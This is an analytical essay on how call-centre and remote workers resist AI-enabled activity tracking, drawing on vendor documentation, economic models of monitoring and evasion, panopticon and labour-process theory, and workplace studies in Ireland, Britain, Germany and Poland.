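# How remote and call-centre workers resist AI-enabled activity tracking, and how far resistance gets them

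## What the software records and how workers can respond

Activity tracking is the use of software to record what workers do on a computer or phone, including their keystrokes, mouse movement, screenshots, applications in use and idle time. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* that employers widely adopted these tools during the coronavirus pandemic and still use a vast range of them. Call-centre agents and remote office workers are tracked in especially close detail, and the two groups overlap because many agents now take calls at home. When the software also takes over a supervisor's work by assigning tasks, rating workers or triggering discipline, the usual term is algorithmic management.

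Workers have resisted tracking in ways ranging from gadgets that move the mouse to strikes and lawsuits. How much each can achieve depends partly on what the software measures and who reads the results.

### One call, from the queue to the supervisor's screen

For *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*, Christl (2023) reviewed several thousand pages of technical documentation from Genesys, a leading vendor of call-centre software, along with material from its competitors. He did the work for Cracked Labs, a research institute in Vienna. The documentation shows which features an employer can switch on, but Christl says it remains unclear how employers use these systems. The call described below therefore takes place in a centre that has switched on most of the features.

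The agent logs in and sets her status to "ready". An incoming call waits in a queue until a routing program picks an agent. Simple routing matches the caller's needs to each agent's listed languages and product knowledge. In predictive routing, the manager chooses a metric to improve, such as call length, and a machine-learning model built on past calls gives each free agent a score that estimates how well she would do on that metric with this caller. The program sends the call to the agent with the highest score, unless low-scoring agents have been idle too long.

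When a call comes in, the system starts a countdown, and if the agent doesn't pick up in time, it changes her status to "not responding". Once she answers, it logs the time of every hold and transfer, and whether she hung up before the customer did. Her screen may also show a script for the call. The system records the audio and, if the employer wants it, her screen. A supervisor can listen live without her knowing.

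Automated call scoring software transcribes the call and rates the agent on wording, tone or outcome, with little or no human listening. The version described in the Genesys documentation is fairly crude. Keyword spotting checks whether the agent used the required greeting and avoided phrases such as "calm down" or "I just work here". Sentiment scoring gives positive points for words such as "perfect" and "thank you" and negative points for words such as "ridiculous" and "unfair". In one sample report, for a call of 3 minutes 24 seconds, the customer scored −30 and the agent +27, which the system added up to −3 for the call. The call counted as negative even though the agent had apparently soothed an angry customer, and agents who handle complaints all day will get many such scores.

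Other vendors rate the agent's voice. Cogito sells software that analyses pace, interruptions and emotional tone, and prompts the agent during the call to show more empathy or energy. According to Christl, agents at an insurance call centre told the journalist Josh Dzieza in 2020 that laughter over the birth of a child set off the empathy alert, and one claimed that saying "sorry" a lot was enough to meet the empathy target. These few accounts can't establish an error rate, but they suggest that such a score can penalise a good call and pass one that shows little real empathy. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*, from 2026, lists the tone and pitch of customer conversations among the things employers now monitor.

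When the call ends, the agent picks a code for its outcome (such as a sale, or a customer who hung up angry) and has a set time to finish the paperwork. By default, an on-screen timer turns yellow when half the allotted time has passed and red at 90%. If she runs over, the system may set her to "not ready", which can count as a breach of her schedule.

All of this reaches the supervisor as a table of named agents, sortable by any column. Alerts go off when someone takes too few calls or puts customers on hold too often. The supervisor can open a recording at the moment the sentiment dipped, fill in an evaluation form and book the agent for coaching. Ratings can also flow back into the routing program and affect which calls she gets next. The main metrics are these:

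| Metric | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Average handle time | The mean time an agent spends on a call and the work that follows it |
| After-call work | Time spent on notes, forms and follow-up once the customer has gone |
| Occupancy | The share of logged-in time that an agent spends handling calls |
| Adherence | Whether the agent's status matches the schedule, breaks included, at each moment of the shift |
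| Service level | The share of incoming calls that the whole team answers within a set number of seconds |

Adherence is probably the least familiar of these and the most intrusive. An agent can break it by logging in early or late. Genesys shows non-adherent agents in yellow and "severely" non-adherent ones in red. The threshold between the two is five minutes by default, but the employer can change it. A supervisor can also add unpaid "payback" periods to a shift to recover lost time. Agents usually have to request a break, and the supervisor can refuse.

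Managers can also change the targets. If the forecast shows more calls than the staff can handle, a manager can hire more people, cut the target handle time or raise the target occupancy. The forecasts draw on past handle times, so when a team speeds up, managers can use its figures to plan for fewer staff. That gives agents a reason to keep their pace down.

### A remote worker's computer

Tracking on an ordinary computer is simpler. A program runs in the background while the worker logs time, and it notes whether any input arrives from the keyboard or mouse. It generally ignores what the input was. Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, counts clicks, scrolls and keystrokes without recording what the freelancer typed, and takes a screenshot six times an hour. Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software to employers, labels each second active or inactive; one mouse movement or keystroke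 makes it active. Then it divides:

activity score = active seconds ÷ 600, for each ten-minute block

An activity score is the share of logged time in which the worker used the keyboard or mouse. A separate idle timer triggers after a single long gap in input, 20 minutes by default at Hubstaff.

Vendors measure activity in different ways. Upwork's meter shows how many minutes out of ten had any activity. WebWork's *Activity level* describes three methods that the employer can choose between, so the same work can get three different scores depending on a setting the worker may never see. The oldest method adds up all the input and divides it by the minutes tracked, so a few frantic minutes can make up for many idle ones. The per-minute method prevents this by scoring ten minutes at about 10% if all the input falls in one of them. The third method counts active seconds.

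The manager sees the score next to the screenshots. Hubstaff shows a block between 20% and 50% in yellow, as a caution, and one below 20% in red, as a warning. Yet Hubstaff's *Idle vs unproductive time* gives the example of an account executive who spends her time on calls, touches the keyboard only to take notes and scores about 10%. Her score would appear in red, though the article says the figure isn't an absolute productivity score. Upwork's *Review a Work Diary* likewise warns clients that phone calls, reading and thinking show low activity. Workstatus, another vendor, puts a usual day of email, articles and calls at around 50% and discourages quotas. Workers and vendors thus agree that the measure is weak, and an employer who turns the score into a pass mark is going against the vendors' advice.

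Call-centre agents at home can face both kinds of tracking at once. Christl found add-ons for the Genesys system that log key presses and mouse clicks, and one that takes a webcam picture every 60 seconds. Employers can also track workers without special software. Privacy International's 2022 investigation, *WFH*, found that a Microsoft Teams administrator could look up a named employee's time on calls and number of messages and meetings.

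*Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026) tested nine monitoring platforms and found that all of them passed identifying details, such as names or email addresses, to outside companies, including Facebook and Google. Three could collect a worker's location at any time, even when the app was in the background. Workers who later win the right to switch the tracker off do not get back the data it has already collected or shared.

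### An invented example

A hypothetical contracts officer spends 40 minutes of an hour drafting and 20 minutes reading, in two ten-minute stretches. Her tracker counts any minute with input as active, and she touches nothing while she reads, so she has 40 active minutes out of 60, a score of 67%. Her employer wants 85%, a threshold that one real remote worker described in an interview. She falls short even though she worked for the whole hour. The 20-minute idle timer never goes off, because each stretch of reading lasts only ten minutes.

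To reach 85% she needs 51 active minutes, 11 more than she has. She could cheat by nudging the mouse once in each of 11 minutes she spends reading, which would take almost no effort but would not advance her work on the contract.

Now suppose her employer switches to counting seconds, and that while drafting she touches the keyboard or mouse in 45 seconds of every minute. Her score drops to 50%, or 1,800 active seconds out of 3,600. A gadget that moved the mouse throughout her reading would add 1,200 seconds and bring her to 83%, which still fails. To pass, she would have to leave it running while she drafts, to fill the pauses between sentences. The finer count mostly increases how much activity she has to fake, and it measures her work no better. Hubstaff's own example of a productive worker, at roughly 84%, would also miss this employer's threshold.

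### What AI adds

Software can do that arithmetic without AI, but needs it to judge speech, text and pictures, which once took a person. A supervisor can listen to only a limited number of calls, whereas Christl cites a brochure in which NICE, a competitor of Genesys, describes capturing "100% of customer interactions" for a client of the outsourcing company Teleperformance. The webcam add-on uses image recognition to flag when an agent leaves her seat or when a phone, pen or sheet of paper comes into view.

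Tung, Sonn and colleagues (2025), in *When ‘Bossware’ Manages Workers*, list ways automation helps employers discipline workers. It flags infractions that a human manager would probably have missed, times work in shorter units, and adds up minor infractions automatically. The automatic totals may be the biggest change for workers. A supervisor can overlook a break that runs two minutes over, and most such overruns used to go no further, but software can now add up forty of them into a disciplinary case.

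The other addition is prediction, though there is less evidence for it. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, told Bussewitz that employers can now build "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict what they will do. Genesys itself uses the word for its reports on agents. The maker of one of the keystroke add-ons in Christl's study suggests using it to "identify disgruntled employees", but that is a sales claim, and typing patterns seem a poor guide to mood.

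### How workers respond

Evasion is hidden action that defeats or distorts tracking. *A Tack in the Shoe and Taking Off the Shoe*, by the sociologist Marx (2009), lists twelve moves people use against surveillance, including avoiding, blocking, masking, refusing and distorting. His workplace example of distorting is holding down computer keys to appear productive. A management researcher quoted by Scientific American describes employees who tap the keyboard now and then while reading a book at lunch. Call-centre agents have fewer chances to do this because a customer is on the line, but they enter many of the status and outcome codes themselves and can choose convenient ones.

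Marx lists several ways employers can respond to resistance: better technology, unpredictable checks, several methods at once, and new rules with penalties. Remote tracking already combines methods. Hubstaff, for example, shows keyboard and mouse activity separately, alongside screenshots, so a gadget that only moves the mouse leaves the keyboard share at zero next to a row of identical screenshots. Marx expects either side's advantage to be temporary. He also notes that someone evading surveillance wants to beat it on one occasion, not to abolish it.

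Slowing down, or soldiering, means deliberately working more slowly than one could, often to keep targets from rising. Unlike evasion, it leaves the data accurate, because the agent really does take longer. A lone slow agent soon stands out in handle-time rankings, so slowing down probably works only when colleagues keep to a similar pace.

Refusal means openly declining to install the program or turn on the camera. An opt-out is a recognised right or option to stop being tracked, either for a few minutes or permanently. Upwork's freelancers have a limited opt-out. They can bill for time they enter by hand, but it appears in a different colour in the diary that the client reads.

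In an open complaint, a worker disputes a score or objects to the tool, either to a manager or in public. The contracts officer could show her boss the contract. Collective action covers petitions, union bargaining and strikes. In some countries it also runs through works councils, which are elected by employees and have legal rights to be informed or consulted. On some matters, the employer needs the council's agreement before acting. Christl notes that employers in Germany and Austria may have to negotiate some call-centre functions with a works council. Legal action takes the dispute to a regulator, tribunal or court. A worker can also quit, but she loses the job, and the tracking may stop only until her next employer installs something similar.

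Most of these responses are workplace-level pushback, meaning action by one or more people within a single employer. Regulation and legislation come from outside and also apply to employers whose staff never objected.

### Four grades of success

"Resistance worked" can mean very different things, so it helps to fix the grades in advance.

1. Escape: one person avoids tracking for a time, and the tool keeps running for everyone else.
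2. Concession: the employer keeps the tool but gives something up, for instance by lowering a threshold, exempting some staff or promising not to use the scores for discipline.
3. Withdrawal: the employer stops using the tool.
4. Enforceable rule: a contract, a law or an official order limits the tracking, and someone outside management can make the employer comply.

The grades are ordered by how hard each result is for the employer to undo. An escape ends when someone notices it. A manager can take back a concession by email, and an employer who has withdrawn a tool can buy another next year. The order is a weaker guide to how much a worker's day improves. Withdrawing a tool removes all its timers, but a rule that only requires notice of tracking may leave every timer running, even though it is grade four. Many attempts get no grade because the employer ignores the objection or fires the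 person who made it.

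## Theories of why workers resist and what limits them

An employer who pays by the hour buys workers' time but wants their effort, which is hard to observe. Economists base the case for monitoring on this gap. An employer can pay for results, as with a sales commission, or pay a fixed wage and monitor how people work. Which is cheaper depends on the job. *(Not) Hanging on the Telephone* (Fernie and Metcalf, 1998) tested this reasoning on a British bookmaker's cashiers and three call centres. In the call centres, it correctly predicted just over two-thirds of the features checked.

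Two of the centres illustrate this logic. A newspaper's classified-advertising desk could measure the revenue each agent brought in. It set no time limit on calls and paid bonuses of up to 53% of basic pay. A government computer helpdesk had no such measure, because its agents passed each fault to an outside contractor for repair. So it tracked the agents' activity (their availability, call length and time taken to assign a fault) and paid at most 7% for performance.

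Monitoring can also protect the pay of people who work hard. The third centre collected parking fines for a London borough, and its 27 agents shared a team bonus worth up to 20% of basic pay. An agent who slacked would bear only a twenty-seventh of any bonus the team lost, and her colleagues could hardly pressure her because agents couldn't see each other's figures. Fernie and Metcalf conclude that the supervisors' monitoring kept agents from slacking. The argument is fair, but individual bonuses would have removed the problem, and the two economists couldn't explain why the centre didn't use them.

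Employers also cite quality and security. Supervisors at the call centres listened in to check that agents were polite and accurate. Boston University's *I spy with my camera eye* reports that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) responded with cameras to more than 7,000 passenger complaints in 2009 about property that vanished during airport screening. It is less clear whether monitoring raises output. *Watched but Not Seen* (Jansen, Noorda and colleagues, 2025) calls the evidence on electronic monitoring and productivity "mixed at best".

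### Rewarding the wrong thing

One reason for the mixed evidence may be that employers reward what they can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out the consequences in a model of a worker with several tasks. She chooses how much effort to put into each, t = (t₁, …, tₙ), at a personal cost C(t). The employer gains B(t) from her work, but observes only noisy signals of it:

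x = μ(t) + ε

Here μ(t) is what the measures would show without error, and ε is the error. The employer pays a fixed sum β plus a rate α for each signal, so the wage is αᵀx + β. The worker then chooses t to maximize αᵀμ(t) − C(t). That expression doesn't include B(t), the value of the work to the employer, so she has no financial reason to pursue it unless the signals happen to track it.

The contracts officer from the earlier example has two tasks, drafting (t₁) and reading (t₂), and her tracker registers only the drafting. Suppose her cost depends only on her total effort, which is the case Holmstrom and Milgrom mainly study. With a bonus on her activity score, she maximises αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂). An hour of reading tires her as much as an hour of drafting but adds nothing to her bonus, so in this simple model any positive α leads her to stop reading contracts altogether. A real contracts officer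 has professional pride and a boss who would eventually notice, so she might not stop entirely, but the bonus would still give her a reason to move time from reading to drafting.

They show that the case for rewarding one activity weakens as other activities competing for the worker's time become harder to measure. A flat wage is sometimes the best contract, even when the employer can measure part of the job well and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. Their main example is teachers' pay. Critics argue that if schools pay by test scores, teachers will stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and drill what the test covers instead. The flat-wage result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

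For example, some agents at the call-centre helpdesk ended calls early to raise the number they had handled, and management began counting "short calls" as well. These agents were still taking calls, but doing it badly. The model also covers outright faking, such as using a mouse mover, because Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for measures that respond to things the employer never wanted. They mention the manipulation of accounting figures.

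An employer can also get more work out of people by restricting their personal activities, and Holmstrom and Milgrom find that these restrictions should be strictest where the work is hard to measure. A salaried clerk should therefore face stricter rules on personal business than a salesperson on commission. An employer could use the same reasoning to defend software that flags shopping sites on a clerk's computer, so their paper is not a case against monitoring. Holmstrom and Milgrom also predicted that employers would rely more on performance pay for people who work from home, because in 1991 an employer could do little to restrict what people did there. Activity tracking has changed that, so the prediction is probably weaker now.

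### When evasion pays

Economists usually treat rule-breaking as a gamble, and the same treatment works for evasion. If a worker cares only about money and doesn't mind risk, she evades when

g > p × L

where g is what she gains, p is the chance that her employer catches her, and L is what she loses if he does.

Take some invented numbers. A mouse-moving gadget gives a remote worker free time that she values at £120 a month. Her employer has a 2% chance of catching her in any month. If he does, he fires her, and she loses £5,000 in pay before she finds another job. Her expected loss is £100, so she uses the gadget. Then the employer buys better detection software, which raises p to 5%:

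| Situation | p | L | p × L | Choice when g = £120 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original software | 2% | £5,000 | £100 | Evade |
| Better detection | 5% | £5,000 | £250 | Don't evade |
| Better detection, but the worker has a scarce skill | 5% | £1,500 | £75 | Evade |

A specialist with a scarce skill finds a new job quickly, so she loses less by being fired. The break-even chance of detection, g ÷ L, is 2.4% for the ordinary worker and 8% for the specialist, so the employer has to catch the specialist more than three times as often to deter her. Even at a 2% monthly chance of detection, a worker who keeps evading for a year has about a 22% chance of being caught.

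Employers can raise L instead of p. The helpdesk in Fernie and Metcalf's study paid somewhat above the local rate and could decline to renew an agent's contract, so a dismissed agent had more to lose. Dismissal is less of a threat when other employers are hiring. New call centres were opening in the region, and Fernie and Metcalf give competition for staff as one reason the helpdesk was moving towards more performance pay.

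The gain g isn't always free time, either. The contracts officer worked for the whole hour and still missed her employer's threshold. Suppose that an honest low score gives her a chance q of being fired. If evasion removes that risk, it is worth q × L to her, and the condition becomes

q × L > p × L, or simply q > p

A worker does better by evading tracking whenever her employer is more likely to fire her for an honest score than to catch her faking a good one, however much she has to lose. A harsh score threshold can therefore push conscientious people into cheating, and the employer will then need better detection just to offset the effect of his own rule.

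The condition leaves out guilt, fear and anger. It also assumes that workers roughly know p, the chance of being caught, though most can only guess. Researchers have used a field experiment on audit rates to test whether people respond to the real chance.

### The electronic panopticon

Workers who can't tell when they are being watched may behave as though they always are. Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the Panopticon, on this principle in the late eighteenth century. Inmates would sit alone in cells around a central tower, where a guard could see them without being seen. The French philosopher Michel Foucault later used the design as a metaphor for discipline in modern society, in which people who might be observed at any moment start to police themselves.

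Fernie and Metcalf applied the metaphor to call centres. They wrote that agents are constantly visible through the supervisor's monitoring screen, so the supervisor's power has been, in Foucault's words, "rendered perfect" and "its actual use unnecessary".

Their evidence for this is weaker than their language suggests. They were studying pay systems, and they sent managers a long questionnaire and spent two to six person-days at each organisation, watching people work and talking to some of them. Their account of what the monitoring software could do came partly from the trade press and a brochure titled "TOTAL CONTROL MADE EASY". They didn't measure whether agents had come to police themselves. One of their three call centres, at a newspaper, hardly fits their description, since its agents answered calls at their own pace and could read one another's results on a whiteboard. The centres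 also paid bonuses, which would seem unnecessary if their control over agents were perfect.

Bain and Taylor (2000), in *Entrapped by the ‘electronic panopticon’?*, attacked the whole approach, reading Fernie and Metcalf as claiming that surveillance worked by "eliminating the possibility of worker resistance". This overstates the claim, because Fernie and Metcalf also say that disaffected agents "still find ways of avoiding work". Some agents took a call and said nothing until the caller gave up. Others stayed on the line after the caller had gone, so that nobody else could get through. The helpdesk's unions were also collectively opposing a plan for steeper performance rewards, though that dispute was about pay. Still, the paper's conclusion encourages Bain and Taylor's reading by calling the Panopticon "truly the vision of the future".

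The rest of Bain and Taylor's reply is more convincing. They accuse supporters of the panopticon thesis of technological determinism, meaning that these supporters assume managers have all the control the software is advertised to give them. Managers still have to read the data, decide what to do about it and deal with the results. At the telecommunications call centre Bain and Taylor studied, which they call Telcorp, agents resisted collectively, joined a union and seriously challenged management. Supporters of the panopticon thesis, where they acknowledge resistance at all, expect it only from individuals looking for a way to escape.

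Workers at the Telcorp call centre organised despite close monitoring, which refutes the idea that such monitoring makes organising impossible. Bain and Taylor go further and argue that if it could happen at Telcorp, it could happen anywhere. That follows only if Telcorp was about as hard a place to organise as any, and organising is surely harder for a freelancer who has never met anyone else working for the same client. We also can't tell from one call centre how often workers succeed.

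Bain and Taylor quote a more careful version of the panopticon argument, made by Graham Sewell and Barry Wilkinson in 1992. In this version, a monitoring system could undermine collective action by detecting the smallest departures from the norm, so that management could single people out for dismissal. This is a definite mechanism, unlike perfect power, and it seems plausible for the first few people who slow down or refuse. It works less well once most of a team has joined in, because an employer who fired them all would have too few people left to answer the phones.

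In a survey that Taylor and Bain ran for finance-sector unions in 2000, 39.5% of call-centre workers named targets among their dislikes and only 9.6% named monitoring, recording or scripts, according to the results Andrew Bibby reproduces. Workers apparently minded what they had to achieve more than being watched, although the categories overlap because managers need monitoring to enforce targets. The figures can't settle the debate over the panopticon, because people who had fully internalised surveillance wouldn't complain about it much either. The theory fits both complaint and silence, which makes it hard to test, and this may be its biggest weakness as an explanation. It is still a good description of what the equipment is for, and Woodcock, who worked undercover in a sales call centre, uses it that way in *Calling for Resistance*.

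### How hiding leads to more watching

The discussion so far has treated p as set by the employer. In *A Self-Fulfilling Cycle of Coercive Surveillance*, Anteby and Chan (2018) argue that workers' attempts to hide can raise it. Their study of TSA screeners at a large urban airport draws on interviews with 89 employees and managers. The agency had installed cameras after complaints about missing property, although managers thought airline staff were the likelier thieves, according to Curtis Chan of Boston College.

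Screeners felt that the cameras caught everything they did, but that managers no longer noticed them as individuals. They believed managers looked for misbehaviour, such as checking a phone, and ignored the moments when a screener helped a stressed passenger. This led them to see the cameras as coercive. They began taking longer breaks and extra bathroom trips, and avoiding their supervisors. Managers took this as a sign that staff needed closer watching and increased the monitoring, which gave the screeners more reason to stay out of sight.

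Jansen and colleagues' survey of 3,089 employees in the Netherlands, conducted between 2018 and 2020, provides some support for the start of this cycle. The more heavily an employer monitored people electronically, the more unrecognised they felt at work. In-person monitoring by supervisors or colleagues showed no such link. This fits the screeners' complaint that they were watched without being noticed, but the survey can't rule out that employers who already treat staff as numbers also buy more monitoring equipment. It also doesn't show that people who feel unrecognised go on to hide.

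Under the evasion condition, more detection should reduce evasion, but the screeners hid more as monitoring increased. Both can be right, because better detection of one kind of evasion may move people to another that is safer and harder to ban. A screener who reads a newspaper at the checkpoint breaks a rule in front of a camera. In the bathroom she is out of the camera's view, and a manager would find it awkward to punish her for being there. The idea is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about measured and unmeasured tasks.

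The cycle also means that workers who evade tracking harm their colleagues. If five people on a team use mouse movers and the employer responds by turning on webcams for everyone, the other members lose privacy and gain nothing.

No one knows how much of the growth in surveillance comes from this cycle. Anteby and Chan studied a single airport, and they offer the cycle as an addition to the usual explanations, cheap technology and managers' wish for control. They don't think it occurs in every organisation. Chan advises managers to ask what the monitoring is for, discuss it with staff and use it partly to help individuals improve. Automatic totals of minor infractions seem likely to make things worse, because they don't show why someone took a long break.

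### Labour process theory

Labour process theory starts from the same gap as the economists' case, but treats it as a conflict of interest. Employers buy people's capacity to work and then have to turn it into actual work. They profit by getting more effort for the same wage, while workers have good reason to limit their effort. On this view, resistance is a normal part of employment that good management cannot remove. The two traditions do overlap, and Fernie and Metcalf note that Karl Marx had already made one of the economists' predictions, that paying by results makes much supervision unnecessary.

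Bain and Taylor write from this tradition, and their most useful point against the panopticon is that employers want obedience only as a means to profit. An employer will therefore tolerate some resistance if ending it would cost more than it saves, for instance because good agents would quit or callers would suffer.

The theory predicts that individuals will constantly resist in small ways wherever managers tighten control, and will find new ways when managers close off the old ones. It also predicts that managers will knowingly tolerate some of this resistance. These small acts win time or dignity for one person but leave the performance target unchanged. For groups, the theory predicts that workers who share targets and scripts will have common grievances, and so some basis for acting together, but it is much vaguer about when they will. Writers in this tradition describe a "frontier of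 control", a line between what managers decide and what workers decide, which moves as each side gains strength. Predicting which way it will move requires an account of where that strength comes from.

This theory can be as hard to test as its rival. Stephen Ackroyd and Paul Thompson urged researchers to study work in ways that let them "see" resistance, which is sensible because so much of it is hidden. But a researcher who expects resistance everywhere may also mistake an ordinary long lunch for it. An act should count as resistance if the worker meant to limit the employer's control, though usually only the worker can say whether she did.

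### Where workers get their power

The power resources approach tries to identify where workers' strength comes from. Schmalz (2025), in *The power resources approach*, distinguishes structural, associational, institutional and societal power, and traces the idea to Erik Olin Wright and Beverly Silver's work on the power of the working class. Structural power comes from workers' ability to withhold labour that the employer needs. Workers get associational power by organising, usually in a union. Laws and agreements give them institutional power, and support from the public or other groups gives them societal power. Applied to tracking, the scheme suggests roughly this:

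| Kind of power | Agents in one call centre | Staff who work from home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural | A walkout makes queues grow within minutes, unless the employer can send the calls elsewhere | Strong for people with scarce skills, weak for people whom the employer can replace in a week |
| Associational | Hundreds of agents may share a building and can talk on breaks | Colleagues may never have met, and may have only the employer's chat system to talk on |
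| Institutional | Union agreements or a works council, where they exist | Often the same rights, but freelancers may fall outside them |
| Societal | Callers deal with agents directly and may take their side | Depends mostly on press attention |

Unions saw early that having workers in one building could help them recruit. In a 1998 paper that Bibby quotes, an international union confederation called call centres "the modern version of mass production" and expected them to be good places to recruit, as factories had been. Bibby adds that hostile management can still make recruiting hard. Agents who move to working from home no longer share a building, though they are still monitored.

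The parking-fine centre shows why the number of agents who refuse matters. It took about 400,000 calls a year, or some 7,700 a week, and new agents had three weeks of training. If the employer fires one of the 27 agents for openly refusing tracking, the centre falls about 850 calls short while a replacement trains, and the other agents can probably absorb that work. If he fires 20 agents who refuse together, the shortfall is about 17,000 calls. An open refuser is certain to be noticed, so p is 1 and the expected loss depends only on L. Acting together lowers the loss each agent can expect because the employer is much less likely to dismiss them, even though dismissal would hurt each of them just as much. Getting 20 agents to refuse is difficult because whoever goes first carries nearly all the risk.

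This approach predicts that a worker with a scarce skill but no organised colleagues can evade tracking, negotiate a private exemption or leave, but that the tracker will stay on for everyone else. A well-organised team that is hard to replace should win concessions and sometimes get the tool withdrawn. Rules that outlast the dispute should require institutional power, because without it the employer can wait until the team has turned over and reintroduce the tracking. An easily replaced remote worker with no union has little power of any kind, so the approach predicts that her resistance will be mostly hidden.

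*Resistance in the Digital Workplace*, a dissertation on the history of call centres at American telephone companies, broadly fits this account. It finds that agents and their union, the Communications Workers of America, won limits on abusive surveillance and on speeding up the work, but that automation, the decline of unions and pressure from financial markets narrowed what they could fight for.

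Critics doubt that the power resources approach explains much. Meardi, in *Understanding power resources in labour relations*, asks whether the search for ever more kinds of power is "just an empiricist taxonomy exercise", and whether its users are looking for good news. Schmalz, Ludwig and Webster (2018), in *The Power Resources Approach*, do present it as a challenge to talk of labour's general decline, and stress that organised workers can act strategically. *Power resource theory revisited* defends the theory but concedes that researchers typically rely on crude indicators such as union density, the share of workers who belong to a union. Union density wouldn't show whether a call centre needs three weeks to train a new agent or can replace one within days. The reasoning can also become circular if researchers explain a win by the workers' power and then cite the win as evidence of that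 power. To avoid this, they have to judge workers' power before the dispute starts, for example by finding out how long the employer would need to replace them and whether it can send their calls to another site.

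## Workplace studies inside call centres

Agents at an Irish sales call centre had their own names for four ways of resisting management: slammin', scammin', smokin' and leavin'. Mulholland (2004), in *Workplace resistance in an Irish call centre*, traces the conflict there to pay, productivity and the pace of work.

*Call Centre Vocabulary* (Karlsson, 2012) describes "slammin'", or faking a sale. On a slow day, an agent who reached only answering machines would talk as though a customer were listening, then log the call as a sale. Bonuses were an important part of earnings, and agents felt that management had cheated them first. One said the company had promised £5.00 an hour, rising to £6.00, but that agents had never got more than £4.50.

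Scammin' covered pretending to be sick, leaving early without permission and not turning up. Smokin' meant taking an extra break, whether or not the person smoked, and it let agents compare grievances about pay, discipline and monitoring. Leavin' meant quitting, which about 8% of the workforce did each month. If everyone were equally likely to quit, about 37% of January's staff would still be there a year later.

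These practices gained individual workers some money and rest but did not change the pay rates or targets. Mulholland saw them as a missed opportunity for the trade union, which had not yet turned the discontent into demands on management.

Faking sales stops working once someone checks the results. At O2's call centre in Limerick, agents phoned customers whose contracts were about to expire to persuade them to renew. The company regularly audited the agents' results, and after one audit it investigated several members of a team. Ireland's Employment Appeals Tribunal later heard how two tricks known in the call centre as "line hanging" and "voice mail manipulations" worked.

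### Undercover in insurance sales

Jamie Woodcock spent six months selling insurance by phone in a British call centre without telling his employer that he was a researcher. Woodcock (2019) reports in *Slammin’, Scammin’, Smokin’, and Leavin’* that agents couldn't fake sales because financial regulations required a recording of every successful sales call and a quality team checked each one. Some agents talked about signing up friends, collecting the bonus and cancelling before the first payment, but they don't seem to have done it.

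The agents were better at avoiding calls altogether. Each half of the shift lasted three and a half hours and began with a "buzz session", in which supervisors ran games and went over the rules. The session had no fixed length, so agents prolonged it by asking questions. One agent asking all the questions would have been obvious, so several took turns, prompting each other with a nod or a raised eyebrow. At best, they delayed the first call by 45 minutes, about a fifth of the half-shift. Supervisors had a reason to go along with it, since they didn't have to work the floor during the session, but their managers would hold them responsible if it ran on too long.

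Supervisors also let agents go home early once they had hit their sales targets. Agents valued this more than any prize, and some tried to trade in their shopping vouchers for time off. Then the call centre's manager found that agents were logged in for only 79% of their paid time, and banned anyone from leaving before the last half-hour. The supervisors needed sales and had lost their best incentive, so they got round the rule by sending successful agents to "training" in another room, where they played games until they could leave. Labour process theory predicts that supervisors will knowingly tolerate this kind of evasion, but here they organised it themselves.

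Every computer displayed a break timer that counted in seconds, but the timer was hard to use for policing breaks. The same setting also covered one-to-one meetings, training and quality checks, so an agent's daily total was a poor measure of her time in the break room. Supervisors had to walk along the rows and read the screens. On the way back from a cigarette, agents would log in and out to reset the timer, then go to the break room at the other end of the floor. If a supervisor came to fetch them, they argued that they had started late. An agent caught with more than fifteen minutes on the timer could face formal discipline.

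Agents gained another unofficial break when the dialling system ran out of numbers. A message appeared on the screens of everyone working on the campaign, and a supervisor had to load a new list by hand. Most agents rested for a while before reporting it. Colleagues frowned on anyone who reported it at once, because that took away the others' choice to take a break.

Sabotage was rarer and less useful. The centre had barely enough headsets, so a damaged one might get an agent off the phones. But when Woodcock reached the floor late one day and found only headsets with frayed cables, his supervisor made him keep calling with an ordinary handset balanced on his shoulder, under threat of losing a day's pay.

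One agent went much further than the others. He stretched the time between calls by pretending to take notes, and hung up as soon as a customer answered. His records showed almost no time on calls, which the system flagged as an anomaly. A supervisor checked his statistics and fired him mid-shift on the call-centre floor. The supervisors then called everyone into a conference room and held him up as a warning for at least half an hour.

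It took no AI to catch him, because his numbers looked unlike anybody else's. The tricks that lasted either involved many people at once, as with the buzz sessions, or left nothing unusual in the records. Managers did single someone out here, as Sewell and Wilkinson had warned, but only a worker who acted alone.

The recordings also had some effect when nobody played them back. *Working the Phones* (Woodcock, 2017) reports that supervisors couldn't listen to every call, but agents worried that an old one might lose them a monthly bonus, and this "kept behaviour in check". This is better evidence for the panopticon than Fernie and Metcalf had, because Woodcock sat among the agents. The worry seems to have affected what agents said to customers more than how hard they tried to avoid calling them.

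Woodcock interprets all of this as a refusal of work. His colleagues were students, musicians and would-be actors, and none described the job as their passion. He suggests that quitting is closer to striking than it looks, and that organisers could turn high turnover into a strength. But employers may not find turnover so threatening. A call-centre manager quoted in a 2001 study by Callaghan and Thompson called it "very costly, but very healthy", because new recruits brought fresh energy.

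Organisers have another way to reach agents who take incoming calls, because anyone can ring them. Woodcock cites research by Şafak Tartanoğlu on Turkish activists who phoned call centres together in a "call attack", so that the company's phone system connected them to many agents at once. The activists talked to the agents about organising and followed up with leaflets and meetings.

### Six interviews in Germany, eleven in Poland

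Bronowicka, Ivanova and colleagues (2020), in *‘Game that you can’t win’*, interviewed call-centre staff in Germany and Poland about a year after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. In Germany they couldn't get access to a company, so they found six people from various call centres by snowball sampling, in which each contact leads to others. In Poland a single company chose the eleven people they interviewed. Only four were operators, and the rest managed, coordinated or led teams.

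The German interviewees described how workers gamed the tracking systems. Several systems counted every contact equally, so an hour on the phone earned as much credit as five seconds spent sending a template email. One man repeatedly picked up the phone and put it down again, and ranked as a strong performer for four months before anyone found out. Woodcock's colleague lost his job for much the same behaviour, probably because his employer measured time on calls, which exposes someone who hangs up, rather than the number of calls, which rewards him.

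Some team leaders didn't want to know how agents reached their numbers. One interviewee from the management side summed up their attitude as "we don't care how you do it". Superiors judged team leaders on their team's combined figures, so an agent's inflated numbers also made her team leader look good, and both had a reason to keep quiet.

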